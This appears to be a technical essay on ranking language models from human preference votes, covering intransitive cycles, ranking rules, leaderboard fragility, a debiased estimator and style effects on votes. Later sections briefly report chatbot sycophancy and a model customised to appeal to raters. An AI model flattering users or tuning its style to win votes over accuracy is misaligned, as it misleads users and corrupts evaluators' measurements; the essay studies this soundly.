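Each pair of models has nine equally likely pairings of responses. A's 9 beats all three of B's responses, and its 4 and 2 each beat only the 1, so A wins five of the nine pairings. Against C, B's 8 beats all three responses, its 6 beats two and its 1 beats none, so B also wins five. Against A, C's 7 and 5 beat two responses each and its 3 beats one, so C wins five as well. A therefore beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9, or about 0.556.

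Martin Gardner described dice with this property in 1970. The rater's preferences over responses are transitive, so the circle comes entirely from the randomness of the policies, whereas the earlier circle of three raters came from disagreement between people. Differences between prompts can also produce a circle. If A, B and C each give one fixed response per prompt, and the rater ranks them A, B, C on one prompt, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on a third, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three prompts.

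The Bradley-Terry model for responses allows such circles. With rewards three times the quality values, A beats B with probability 0.545, B beats C with 0.551 and C beats A with 0.551. This particular circle disappears if the rater's choices are noisy enough. With rewards half the quality values, for example, A beats B with probability only 0.491, so the order is B, C, A.

All three policies have the same average reward, so they would tie in a ranking by average reward. Such a ranking can never be circular. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the mean logit equals a difference in average reward, so it shares this advantage. However, as described earlier, probabilities close to 0 or 1 can dominate the mean logit.

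These circles are compatible with the theorem by Zhang and Ranganath, mentioned earlier, that under the Bradley-Terry model a policy that always writes the response with the highest reward has the best win rate against any comparator. Here that policy would always write the 9. With the consistent rater, it would beat A five times out of six and the other two every time. Moving probability from a worse response to a better one improves a policy's score against every comparator, until all the probability is on the best response.

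The same reasoning ranks two ordinary policies when we can turn one into the other by moving probability only to better responses. A, B and C can't be ranked this way, because each has a response that is better than its counterpart in another policy and one that is worse. The theorem identifies the best possible policy but does not rank the others. If A, B and C are the only models available, the best choice against A is C, the best against B is A, and the best against C is B.

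### How often circles occur

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect circles among responses. If there are at least three raters and their rankings are random, the probability that n responses contain a majority circle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. The proof divides the responses into separate groups of three or four. Each group has a fixed chance of forming a circle, so with enough groups at least one almost certainly does.

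The guarantee can require many responses before it becomes useful. In one case, the proof uses a chance of only 1/2,304 per group of four responses, so the bound doesn't reach one half until there are about 6,400 responses, though the true probability may be much higher. But real responses often differ in ways that most raters agree on, which makes circles rarer than they would be if rankings were random. Even when poor responses form a circle, one good response can still beat them all.

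There is less evidence on circles between whole models. Dudík and colleagues cite work on search engines in which often no option beat all the others. For language models, *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) compared five sets of responses from small models, using a program trained on human annotations as the judge, and found a clear order with no circle. However, the win rates didn't quite fit the Bradley-Terry model. The second-weakest set beat the weakest 59.3% of the time and lost to the middle one 60.7% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the middle set should then have beaten the weakest 69% of the time, but it did so 72% of the time.

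Few circles have been measured in human votes between chatbots, partly because they are hard to establish. Detecting a win rate of 5/9 with 80% power takes about 630 comparisons, and a circle requires three such results. If the tests are independent, all three succeed only about half the time.

Noise also creates circles that aren't real. If three models are equally good, the observed winner of each pair is a coin toss, and two of the eight possible outcomes are circles. We should therefore expect about a quarter of all triples of closely matched models to form circles by chance. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which looks for inconsistent verdicts by automated judges on single instructions, reduces this problem by counting a win only when the judge's preference exceeds a threshold of 0.525. A study of human votes could also use a threshold, but would need to set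 it according to the sample size.

### Five ranking rules

A leaderboard has to turn a table of win rates into a ranking. Here p_ij is the expected preference for model i over model j, and K is the number of models. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 55% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The preferences contain no cycle, and A beats both other models. The table shows how adding an exact copy of C under another name affects five ranking rules. It assumes that every pair is compared equally often, and it gives Bradley-Terry scores on the scale where a 400-point difference means odds of 10 to 1.

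| Rule | A, B and C | With a copy of C added |
|---|---|---|
| Borda score | A 0.575, B 0.550, C 0.375 | B 0.600, A 0.567, C 0.417 |
| Bradley-Terry | A leads B by 12 points | B leads A by 18 points |
| Rank centrality | A 0.41, B 0.36, C 0.23 | B 0.32, A 0.31, C 0.19 |
| Condorcet winner | A | A |
| Von Neumann winner | A, 100% of the time | A, 100% of the time |

**Borda score.** This is a model's average win rate against the others,

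Borda score of i = (1/(K − 1)) × Σ_{j≠i} p_ij.

It always exists, it is easy to explain, and an evaluator can estimate it without assuming anything about how preferences between different pairs are related. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that counting methods like this one make no use of indirect comparisons. If models A and C have never been compared directly, their results against B are not used to compare them.

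The greater weakness is that the score depends on the list of opponents. B does especially well against C, so adding a second copy of C lifts B above A, although neither A nor B has changed. Dudík and colleagues describe this as a failure of "independence of clones". The score measures how often a model wins against a random opponent from the list, so it is useful only if the list is. An evaluator can fix the list in advance, or give near-identical versions of a model a single combined weight.

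The Bradley-Terry model gives each language model one score and uses the logistic function to turn differences between scores into win rates. Its main advantage is that it needs few numbers. As Fang and colleagues note, a full table of win rates for K language models has K(K − 1)/2 separate numbers, while the Bradley-Terry model has K − 1. With 100 language models, that is 4,950 against 99. A leaderboard can therefore rank models that have never been compared directly, provided that a chain of comparisons connects them. However, the scores can misrepresent the win rates in ways that depend on the data collected.

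**Rank centrality.** Imagine a user who moves between models. At each step the user considers another model at random and switches from i to j with probability p_ji, otherwise staying put. The score of a model is the share of time the user spends with it in the long run. If w_i is that share, the scores solve

w_i × Σ_{j≠i} p_ji = Σ_{j≠i} w_j p_ij,

which says that the user leaves each model as often as they arrive. When the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, w_i is proportional to e raised to the model's score, so the two rules agree. When it doesn't, rank centrality gives more credit for beating strong models than for beating weak ones, because the user spends more time with strong models. Even so, the copy of C reverses the order of A and B.

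The results depend on the rule for how the user moves between models. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, use a version in which the user always switches. With only two models, the user then alternates between them and spends half the time with each, even if one wins 90% of comparisons. With three or more models, this version separates good models from bad but shrinks the gaps between them.

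**Condorcet winner.** Model i is the Condorcet winner if it beats every other model, meaning p_ij > ½ for all j ≠ i. Adding copies of losing models doesn't change the winner. This criterion suits a company that wants one model and doesn't want users to prefer an available alternative. The size of the wins doesn't matter, so A would remain the winner if it beat C only 50.1% of the time. The criterion doesn't rank the models below first place, and no winner exists if the models beat each other in a circle.

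The Copeland rule, which counts how many opponents each model beats, always produces a ranking but is again sensitive to copies. In the circle, each model beats one other, but if someone adds a copy of B, A beats two models and ranks first alone.

**Von Neumann winner.** This is the random mixture of models introduced at the start, which wins at least half the time against any opponent. If the mixture uses model i with probability w_i, the condition is

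Σ_i w_i p_ij ≥ ½ for every model j.

A von Neumann winner always exists. Imagine a game in which two players each choose a model and a rater's preference decides who wins. Both players have the same options, so neither can have an advantage. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, then implies that some random way of choosing wins at least half the time on average, whatever the opponent does. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is also the only von Neumann winner. Adding copies of a model only splits its probability among them. Munos and colleagues use the same idea, which they call a Nash equilibrium, as a goal for training, and search over all possible policies instead of a list of trained models.

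In the circle with three win rates of 5/9, the mixture uses each model a third of the time. When the win rates are unequal, the weights can be surprising. Pásztor and colleagues work them out for a population with three types of rater. A share α₁ ranks the models A, B, C, a share α₂ ranks them B, C, A, and a share α₃ ranks them C, A, B. If every share is below one half, the mixture uses A with probability 1 − 2α₃, B with probability 1 − 2α₁ and C with probability 1 − 2α₂.

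With shares of 45%, 35% and 20%, A beats B 65% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and C beats A 55% of the time. B has the highest Borda score, 0.575, but the mixture uses B only 10% of the time, compared with 60% for A and 30% for C. The weights make the mixture hard to beat, and each model's weight depends on how the other two perform against each other. Models shouldn't be ranked by weight, because the weights don't measure quality.

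A company may also not want to switch between models at random, because users expect consistent behaviour. For choosing which model to deploy, the von Neumann winner is mostly useful as a warning that no model beats all the others, which is the case when it puts substantial weight on several models.

For a published ranking, the Borda score against a fixed, named list of models is usually the best default, because readers can tell exactly what it measures. The report should also include the full table of pairwise win rates, so that readers can see whether one model beats all the others and whether any preferences form a circle. Bradley-Terry scores make sense when many pairs have few or no comparisons, if the evaluator checks how well the scores reproduce the available win rates.

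### When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong

Fitting the model by maximum likelihood, the usual method, gives scores s that satisfy

Σ_{j≠i} n_ij [ p̂_ij − σ(s_i − s_j) ] = 0

for every model i, where n_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j and p̂_ij is the observed win rate. In words, the fitted scores reproduce each model's total number of wins. They need not reproduce its wins against any particular opponent.

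In the example with A, B and C, if every pair is compared equally often, the fitted win rates are 52% for A over B, 63% for A over C and 62% for B over C. The true values are 60%, 55% and 70%, so each fitted rate is wrong by about 8 percentage points. More votes would not reduce these errors. When all pairs have equal numbers of comparisons, the fitted order is always the Borda order, by the argument given earlier for reward models. Fleisig and colleagues make this connection for leaderboards and conclude that leaderboard rankings, like the Borda count, are sensitive to which other models are included.

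With unequal numbers, the order also depends on who meets whom. Take the circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9, and suppose that the evaluator leaves out one of the pairs:

| Pairs compared | Fitted order |
|---|---|
| A with B, B with C | A, B, C |
| B with C, C with A | B, C, A |
| C with A, A with B | C, A, B |
| All three, equally often | Three-way tie |

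A ranks first if it is compared only with B, and last if it is compared only with C. In each of the first three rows, the statistical model fits the observed win rates perfectly, so no check on those data would reveal a problem. Pásztor and colleagues use the same example with three equal groups of raters. They mistakenly write that all the raters prefer A to B and B to C. Only two-thirds do in each case, but a majority is enough for the result.

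The fitted ranking can also contradict a pair's direct comparisons when that pair is compared less often than the others. If A–B and B–C comparisons are each three times as common as C–A comparisons, A's fitted score is about 31 points higher than C's, although C wins 56% of their direct comparisons. Roughly speaking, when the results in a circle conflict, the fit is worst for the pair with the least data. Reweighting the votes so that all pairs count equally, as described for public arenas, restores the three-way tie, but it can't help if a pair never meets.

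The model can fail even when the preferences don't form a circle. Fang and colleagues explain that it implies strong stochastic transitivity, meaning that if i beats j and j beats k, i must beat k by at least the larger of the two margins. In the earlier example, A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, so A should beat C at least 70% of the time, but it does so only 55% of the time. Replacing the logistic curve with another doesn't help, because any model in which the win rate depends only on the difference between scores, and increases with it, implies the same condition.

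More flexible models are harder to fit. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) proves that no parametric model with a concave log-likelihood can produce circles. A concave log-likelihood has no separate peaks, so a standard algorithm can't get stuck at an inferior one. The paper's alternative gives each item a position in several dimensions, compares the items separately in each dimension and picks the item that wins in most of them. With three dimensions it can represent any win rates among three items, as well as longer circles. This model describes the win rates better, but turning them into a ranking still requires choosing a rule.

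### How stable rankings are

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes one would have to remove to change the leader. Trying every set of votes would take far too long, so they used an approximation. For a pair of closely ranked models, they estimated how much each vote affects the difference between their scores, removed the most influential votes and refitted the Bradley-Terry model. The refit is exact, so the changes they report are real. The search can miss small sets of votes that would change the leader, so a ranking that passes the test might still be fragile.

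Removing about two of the 57,000 votes (0.003%) in a Chatbot Arena dataset was enough to change the top model. The leaders on MT-bench were harder to displace, which Huang and colleagues think is due to its expert raters and carefully written questions. A wider gap between the leading models would also make them harder to displace, and Huang and colleagues found that sensitivity depends on the size of the gaps. Rankings based on human votes were not consistently more or less fragile than those based on automated judges.

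*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, May 2026) extended the method to adding votes and flipping vote outcomes. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi used seven datasets, two of which record sports results. The table shows how many changes their search needed to replace the leader.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Removals | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
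| Chatbot Arena, 64 models | 57,477 | 5 (0.01%) | 3 (0.01%) |
| Chatbot Arena, automated judges | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 6 (0.01%) |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 50 (0.17%) | 25 (0.08%) |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 179 (1.70%) | 12 (0.11%) |
| MT-bench, human raters | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) | 46 (1.37%) |
| NBA basketball, top 50 | 109,892 | 24 (0.02%) | 15 (0.01%) |
| ATP tennis, top 10 | 278 | 6 (2.16%) | 3 (1.08%) |

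A flip takes a win from one model and gives it to the other, so it should change the gap between them about twice as much as a removal. Most rows fit this pattern, but WebDev Arena has 179 removals against 12 flips, probably because the search missed a smaller set of removals. The counts are therefore best read as upper limits. The basketball figures show that this sensitivity is not limited to language models or careless voters.

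The square root of the sample size gives a better sense of scale than percentages like 0.01%, which sound alarming. Suppose two models meet n times and the leader has k more wins than losses. Bringing them level requires removing k of the leader's wins. If the lead is just significant at the 5% level, k is about 1.96√n, which is 62 out of 1,000 comparisons (6%) but 1,960 out of a million (0.2%). In a large dataset, removing a small percentage of carefully chosen votes can therefore overturn even a statistically significant lead.

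When two or five votes are enough to swap the top two models, however, the lead was almost certainly much smaller than its margin of error, and a confidence interval would already have shown that the models were too close to separate. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter criterion, under which the lower-ranked model must overtake the other by enough that their confidence intervals don't overlap. Meeting it took 13 times as many changes on average, but on several datasets that was still no more than 5% of the comparisons. When they changed randomly chosen votes instead of the most influential ones, up to 30 changes barely affected the overall order.

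These studies are good evidence that the order of neighbouring models means little, but only weak evidence that rankings as a whole are unreliable. A leaderboard can show the uncertainty in that order by giving each model a range of places. A model's best possible place is one plus the number of models that are significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of models, K, minus the number that are significantly worse.

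Removing a whole model can change a ranking more than removing a few votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that removing an influential model can reorder much of a leaderboard, as one would expect if scores depend on the list of opponents. Anyone who wants to promote a particular model can exploit these weaknesses.

### A framework without the Bradley-Terry assumption

The method of Frauen and colleagues, called DMLRank, separates the choice of a ranking rule from the estimation of the scores. The evaluator first defines the scores as a function of the preference probabilities. For each prompt x, let p(x) be the table of probabilities that raters prefer each model's response to each other model's, with separate entries for ties if needed. Any rule that turns this table into scores is a function F, and the quantity to estimate is

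θ = E_x[ F(p(x)) ],

the average of the scores over prompts. The Borda score and rank centrality fit this definition directly. For the Bradley-Terry model, F takes the logit of every probability and finds the scores whose differences come closest to these logits. When F uses every pair equally, a model's score is the sum of its logits against the other models, divided by K. If the Bradley-Terry model holds on each prompt, this recovers the average of the true scores. If it doesn't, the scores are still well defined and don't depend on who met whom.

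These scores differ from those a leaderboard gets by fitting a single Bradley-Terry model to all its votes. In the first section's table with two kinds of prompt, A beats B 60% of the time on average, but averaging the logits for the two kinds gives A a lead that corresponds to 66%. Both figures are correct, but it would be misleading to read 66% as a win rate. The Borda score avoids this problem because it is linear, so averaging over prompts before or after applying F gives the same result.

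The second step is estimation. An evaluator could train a model g to predict the preference probabilities and average F(g(x)) over the prompts. Frauen and colleagues call this the plug-in estimate. It inherits every error in g, so they add a correction that uses the human labels:

θ̂ = average over prompts of { F(g(x)) + Σ_{labelled pairs (j,k)} [F′_jk / e_jk(x)] × [L_jk − g_jk(x)] }.

The last bracket is the error of g on a pair that a person has judged. Dividing by e_jk(x), the probability of collecting a label for that pair, compensates for pairs that people rarely judge. The derivative F′_jk measures how much the scores change when the pair's preference probability changes, so errors that don't affect the scores receive no correction. The doubly robust estimator for old comparisons has the same structure.

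For example, with Borda scores for 20 models and one random pair out of 190 judged on each prompt, the derivative is 1/19 and e is 1/190, so each error is multiplied by 10. If g predicts that model A wins 60% of its comparisons but raters choose it in only 50%, the average error in those comparisons is −0.1, which becomes −1 when multiplied. A takes part in a tenth of all comparisons, so the correction lowers its score by 0.1, from 0.6 to the correct 0.5.

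The method splits the data into parts and corrects each part with a model trained on the others, so that g doesn't look more accurate than it is. An automated judge's verdicts can be an extra input to g. They make g more accurate if the judge is good, and training can give them little or no weight if the judge is poor.

The method also produces simultaneous confidence intervals, which are designed to contain all the true scores at once 95% of the time. Ordinary intervals don't, for the same reason that running many tests tends to produce false differences. With 20 models, the simple Bonferroni correction widens each interval from 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate to about 3.0.

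### Which labels to buy

Frauen and colleagues also derive a rule for spending a limited budget on new labels. It minimises the sum of the variances of all the scores. For labels without ties, the best probability of labelling a pair is proportional to

|F′_jk| × √( p_jk(1 − p_jk) / cost of the label ),

where |F′_jk| is the combined size of the effects on all the scores. The evaluator sets the proportion so that the expected cost matches the budget, and keeps every probability above a minimum so that no pair disappears. A label that costs four times as much should be bought half as often. Since p is unknown, the evaluator needs a preliminary estimate from old data or an automated judge.

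Frauen and colleagues interpret the rule as favouring pairs on which people disagree, which is correct for Borda scores because the derivative is constant. A pair with a preference probability of 0.95 gets less than half as many labels as an even pair. For their Bradley-Terry scores, the rule instead favours pairs on which people agree, because the derivative of the logit, 1/(p(1 − p)), grows faster than the standard deviation shrinks. The pair at 0.95 then gets 2.3 times as many labels as the even pair. An evaluator must therefore choose the ranking rule before collecting labels, because data collected efficiently for one rule may be inefficient for another.

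### What the experiments found

Frauen and colleagues tested the method mostly on artificial data, where they knew the true scores. The table compares the plug-in and corrected estimates computed from 1,000 observations. Coverage is the share of 100 runs in which the intervals contained the true scores, and the target is 95%.

| Scores | Plug-in error | Corrected error | Plug-in coverage | Corrected coverage |
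|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.38 | 0.15 | 17% | 94% |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.62 | 0.25 | 9% | 90% |
| Rank centrality | 0.52 | 0.27 | 12% | 91% |

The correction reduced the error by about half or more and made the intervals usable. The Bradley-Terry intervals were the least reliable, with 85% coverage at 2,000 observations and 90% at 3,000. This may be because the correction involves a derivative that is very large for lopsided pairs. It is 101 at a probability of 0.99, compared with 4 at 0.5.

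DMLRank's general version was less accurate than an estimator that assumed the Bradley-Terry model when the artificial preferences followed that model exactly, and more accurate when they departed from it.

The evidence for the label-buying rule is much weaker. With the same budget, its mean squared error was lower than that of random labelling by 8% for Borda scores, 4% for Bradley-Terry scores and 15% for rank centrality. These differences were well within the margins of error over 50 runs, though Frauen and colleagues take them as confirmation of the theory. Random labelling is simpler, needs no preliminary estimate and seems to lose little accuracy in this setting.

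They also applied the method to 32,980 prompts from Chatbot Arena with 20 models, or about 170 votes for each pair. All three rules gave rankings largely consistent with an earlier published one, though the Bradley-Terry scores differed from it the most. The plug-in intervals had almost no width, which would have made nearly every difference look certain. Nobody knows the true ranking of these models, so this test can't show which rule or estimate was most accurate.

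DMLRank still requires the evaluator to choose a rule, and F must be differentiable. This excludes the Copeland count, because a model's number of wins jumps when a preference probability crosses one half. The estimates become unstable if some pairs are very rare on certain prompts, because the correction then divides by a number close to zero. The intervals treat observations as independent, so an evaluator would have to widen them if each rater judged many pairs.

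The method also assumes that, for a given prompt, whether a pair receives a label does not depend on which response the rater would prefer. On a public site, visitors decide whether to vote. If they tend to leave without voting when both answers are poor, or when the better one has already solved their problem, the remaining labels are a biased sample, and the correction can't detect this bias.

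## Length, formatting and other influences on the choice

With enough labels, an evaluator can show almost beyond doubt that raters prefer model A to model B. This doesn't establish that A's answers are more accurate or useful, because raters may have chosen them for being longer, tidier or friendlier. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. They treat the preferred answer as the one that better suits the person who asked, rather than as the correct one.

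### Formatting and length in a French arena

Compar:IA is a French government website where users compare two anonymous models, much as on Chatbot Arena. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 of its French-language votes, leaving out ties. They measured only the text on screen when the user voted, because about one in nine conversations continued afterwards.

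The table comes from a Bradley-Terry model with a score for each of 116 language models and terms for differences in presentation between the two responses. For each feature, the table shows how much higher a response's odds of winning were when its lead over the other response was one standard deviation larger.

| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
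|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

An 11% increase in the odds raises an even chance of winning to 52.6%. Vocabulary variety is the share of different words within each stretch of 50 words, and it may partly reflect technical terms. The figures for lists in the last column and for code blocks in the middle column are not statistically significant.

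Most of the numbers shrink from left to right because these features tend to occur together. A long answer usually has more headings, lists and bold text than a short one, so the data can't show how much each contributes by itself.

The associations also varied with the length of the conversation and of the answers. In a model with only formatting features, bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of being chosen when users voted after one exchange, and 7.4% higher odds after several. Users decide whether to continue, so this difference doesn't prove that longer conversations make people care less about formatting. Extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds among shorter answers and 6.3% among longer ones.

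These effects are modest for a single vote, but many of the 116 models have similar ratings, so a small adjustment to a model's rating can change its rank by many places. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting, Mistral Large 2512 fell from 3rd place to 24th and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 models by at least ten places, although the adjusted and raw ratings had a correlation of 0.93.

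### Other arenas, tone and citations

The size of these effects varies between sites, so an evaluator shouldn't reuse an adjustment estimated on another site. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people compared chatbots that ten AI agents had trained from the same base model. In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that named a winner. When the analysis included several features together, however, lists and bold text had the largest coefficients in that round. In the second round, length had the largest coefficient and bold text had a coefficient close to zero. On Chatbot Arena in 2024, length had by far the largest coefficient.

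Tone also influences the choice. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used a language model to label the tone of chatbots' responses. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

In *Search Arena*, users preferred responses with more citations, even if the cited pages were irrelevant. A program checked the citations in about 800 conversations, and the coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges of answers to research questions instead preferred fewer but more varied citations, and penalised mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list. Part of the difference may be that readers can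 see a mismatch on the page but have to open a source to check whether it supports a claim.

### Whether raters notice factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers mark errors in 900 responses and another rate each response's overall quality. Quality ratings fell most when a response refused a reasonable request, and much less when it contained a factual error.

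In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models sound either cautious or assertive. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than Hosking and colleagues did in their own careful check, and they missed more errors in assertive responses. They also thought cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the careful check found fewer in the cautious responses.

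The problem persists with newer models. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people correct answers, false answers and, in most groups, refusals. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones. But they were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, by about 1.6 points judging from the reported averages. Participants rated one response at a time, but the result suggests that a model that guesses would often beat one that admits it can't answer.

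People who rely on a chatbot may be especially likely to miss its errors. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), when the chatbot's first answer was wrong, participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to reach the right answer. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) examines sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Novices who solved problems with one of two chatbots mostly failed to notice the effect of sycophancy, and they rated the two chatbots equally helpful and reliable.

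Preferences still carry some information about accuracy. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), raters who could see the source material judged the two answers equally good in 39 of 96 pairs. In the other 57, they chose the answer with the higher automated correctness score 41 times, or 72% (interval 59% to 82%).

Even at that rate, a large difference in accuracy has a small effect on the win rate. Suppose A answers 80% of questions correctly and B 70%, independently of each other. Raters pick the correct answer 72% of the time when only one is correct, and choose at random otherwise. Only A is right on 24% of questions and only B on 14%, so A's win rate is

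0.24 × 0.72 + 0.14 × 0.28 + 0.62 × 0.5 = 0.522.

If B's answers also have one standard deviation more bold text, and this does raise B's odds by 11%, A's win rate drops to 0.498, so B wins slightly more often despite being less accurate.

### How style adjustment works

Style adjustment estimates what the ratings would be if both responses had the same style. Chatbot Arena introduced it in August 2024, in a post that first appeared as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). The method, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, set out in detail, has four steps:

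1. For each response, measure the length in tokens and count the headings, lists and pieces of bold text.
2. For each comparison and each feature, compute the relative difference z = (f_A − f_B)/(f_A + f_B), where f_A and f_B are the two measurements. For lengths of 520 and 500 tokens, z is 0.02. For 40 and 20 tokens it is 0.33, although the gap is again 20 tokens.
3. Add these differences to the Bradley-Terry regression, so that the probability that a rater prefers A's response is σ(s_A − s_B + γz). Each feature has its own coefficient γ, and the regression estimates the coefficients and the models' scores together.
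4. Rank the models by their scores s. The difference s_A − s_B now gives the log-odds that A wins when z is zero, meaning that the two responses match on every measured feature.

Suppose A always writes 300 tokens and B always writes 200, so z = 100/500 = 0.2. Without adjustment, A leads by 0.4 on the log-odds scale, which corresponds to a win probability of 0.60. If the coefficient for length is 1.5, length accounts for 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 of the lead. The remaining 0.1 corresponds to a win probability of 0.52.

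In this example, z is the same in every comparison of A with B, so the coefficient has to come from other comparisons, in which length varies. Because every model has its own score, the coefficient mainly reflects whether a given model wins more often when its answer is unusually long. Including model scores in the regression makes a big difference on compar:IA, where bold text went with 29.1% higher odds without them and 11.0% higher odds with them.

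### What the adjustment assumes

The main assumption is that responses with different styles don't also differ in quality in ways that the regression leaves out. This may not hold, because length isn't assigned at random. A model may write more because it has included a step that the user needs, and a rater who prefers that answer is responding to the step. In the example, the same votes are consistent with A leading in quality by 0.4, if the whole 0.3 reflects useful content, or by 0.1, if the 0.3 is only a reaction to length.

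The adjustment can also remove too little of raters' preference for length. If models tend to ramble when they don't know the answer, long responses will lose more often for that reason, and the length coefficient will be too small.

The adjustment also applies one coefficient to every prompt and every model. In *Search Arena*, the coefficient for length was 0.334 overall but 0.156 for simple factual questions, so a single coefficient over-corrects on some prompts and under-corrects on others.

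Adjusted ratings can be hard to interpret, as one model in *RSI Arena* shows. Between the two rounds, its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its rating relative to a common reference model rose by 172 points even after adjustment for length and formatting. Answers of 61 tokens are often too short to be much use, so the longer answers may well have been better. But a single coefficient may also fail to capture the effect of such a large change in length.

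The adjusted ranking depends on which features the analyst includes. On compar:IA, gpt-oss-120b fell 19 places after adjustment for formatting and 48 after adjustment for all the features. Removing the effect of emoji is easy to justify if the aim is to measure substance, but it's much less clear that varied vocabulary is a distraction.

### Raw or adjusted rankings

Chatbot Arena has shown adjusted rankings by default since May 2025, and compar:IA also adjusts by default. Li and colleagues explain why by imagining two models, one with correct but terse answers and one with weaker answers in long, attractive prose. Readers can't tell from a single raw score which model is better at what. Adjustment may also reduce the incentive to design models mainly to impress raters. The experimental Llama 4 model that Meta had customised to appeal to raters dropped in the ranking when Arena adjusted for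 tone and emoji as well as formatting.

The case for raw rankings is that users will read the answers as the model writes them. Kraus and Kroll argue that when users need to agree with a model's decisions, such as which points belong in a summary, developers should evaluate the model on those users' preferences. In the second round of *RSI Arena*, NVIDIA's chatbot won 39 of 65 comparisons with the one that GPT-6 Astra had trained, and lost 18. After adjustment for style, their ratings were 7 points apart, which corresponds to a win rate of 51%. A company choosing between the two for its customers should give more weight to the raw result, because the customers will see each chatbot's answers in its own style.

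Better agreement with tests of ability would strengthen the case for adjusted rankings, but there is no evidence of this from compar:IA. Across 38 models, the raw ranking correlated at 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The correlation was 0.703 after adjustment for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. The formatting-adjusted ranking also correlated less strongly than the raw one with each of six individual benchmarks, though none of the differences was conclusive.

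Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the raw and adjusted rankings and stating what the adjustment removes, which seems right. The raw ranking is the right one for predicting what people will choose. A large gap between a model's two positions is a reason to investigate its answers, but it doesn't show which position better reflects their quality.

### Separating style from substance

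The most direct way to test the influence of style is to change it and leave the content alone. A program can remove bold, heading and bullet formatting from a response without changing a word. The evaluator then shows raters B's response next to either the original or the stripped version of A's, chosen at random, and compares A's two win rates. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points with 80% power takes about 3,100 labels, four times as many as detecting a win rate of 0.55, because each win rate comes from only half the labels and both contain error. Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they hoped to run randomised trials, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for them two years later.

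Length and tone are harder to edit without also changing the content. When Hosking and colleagues told models to sound cautious, the refusal rate rose from 3.5% to 24%, so the instruction changed the content as well as the tone. If an editor shortens a response, someone should check that the edit removed nothing useful.

Such an experiment can show that formatting wins votes, but not that it misleads anyone. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis of 103 studies, which found that headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people learn on average. To find out whether formatting helps, an evaluator could test whether readers of the formatted version find the right information faster or remember more of it.

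Expert raters with time to verify claims can catch errors that users miss. As described earlier, GPT-4-Turbo won more often with graduate students who checked facts than with the site's ordinary users. But experts may not know what the user wanted. In *Search Arena*, three experts agreed with users 68% of the time, excluding ties, and some of the disagreement may have arisen because users knew their own needs better. Experts are therefore most useful for marking errors, with the choice of the better answer left to users.

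It also helps to have different people judge accuracy and preference. Hosking and colleagues included some responses that belonged to a different prompt. Crowdworkers marked these as less factual, even though they were told to judge the facts regardless of the request. A poor overall impression had apparently affected their judgement of accuracy.

An evaluator who has labels for both preference and factual errors can take the pairs in which only one response contains an error and report how often raters preferred the response with the error. If the figure is 10%, preferences are a reasonable guide to accuracy on those prompts, but if it is close to 50%, the win rate is almost no help in judging which model makes fewer errors.
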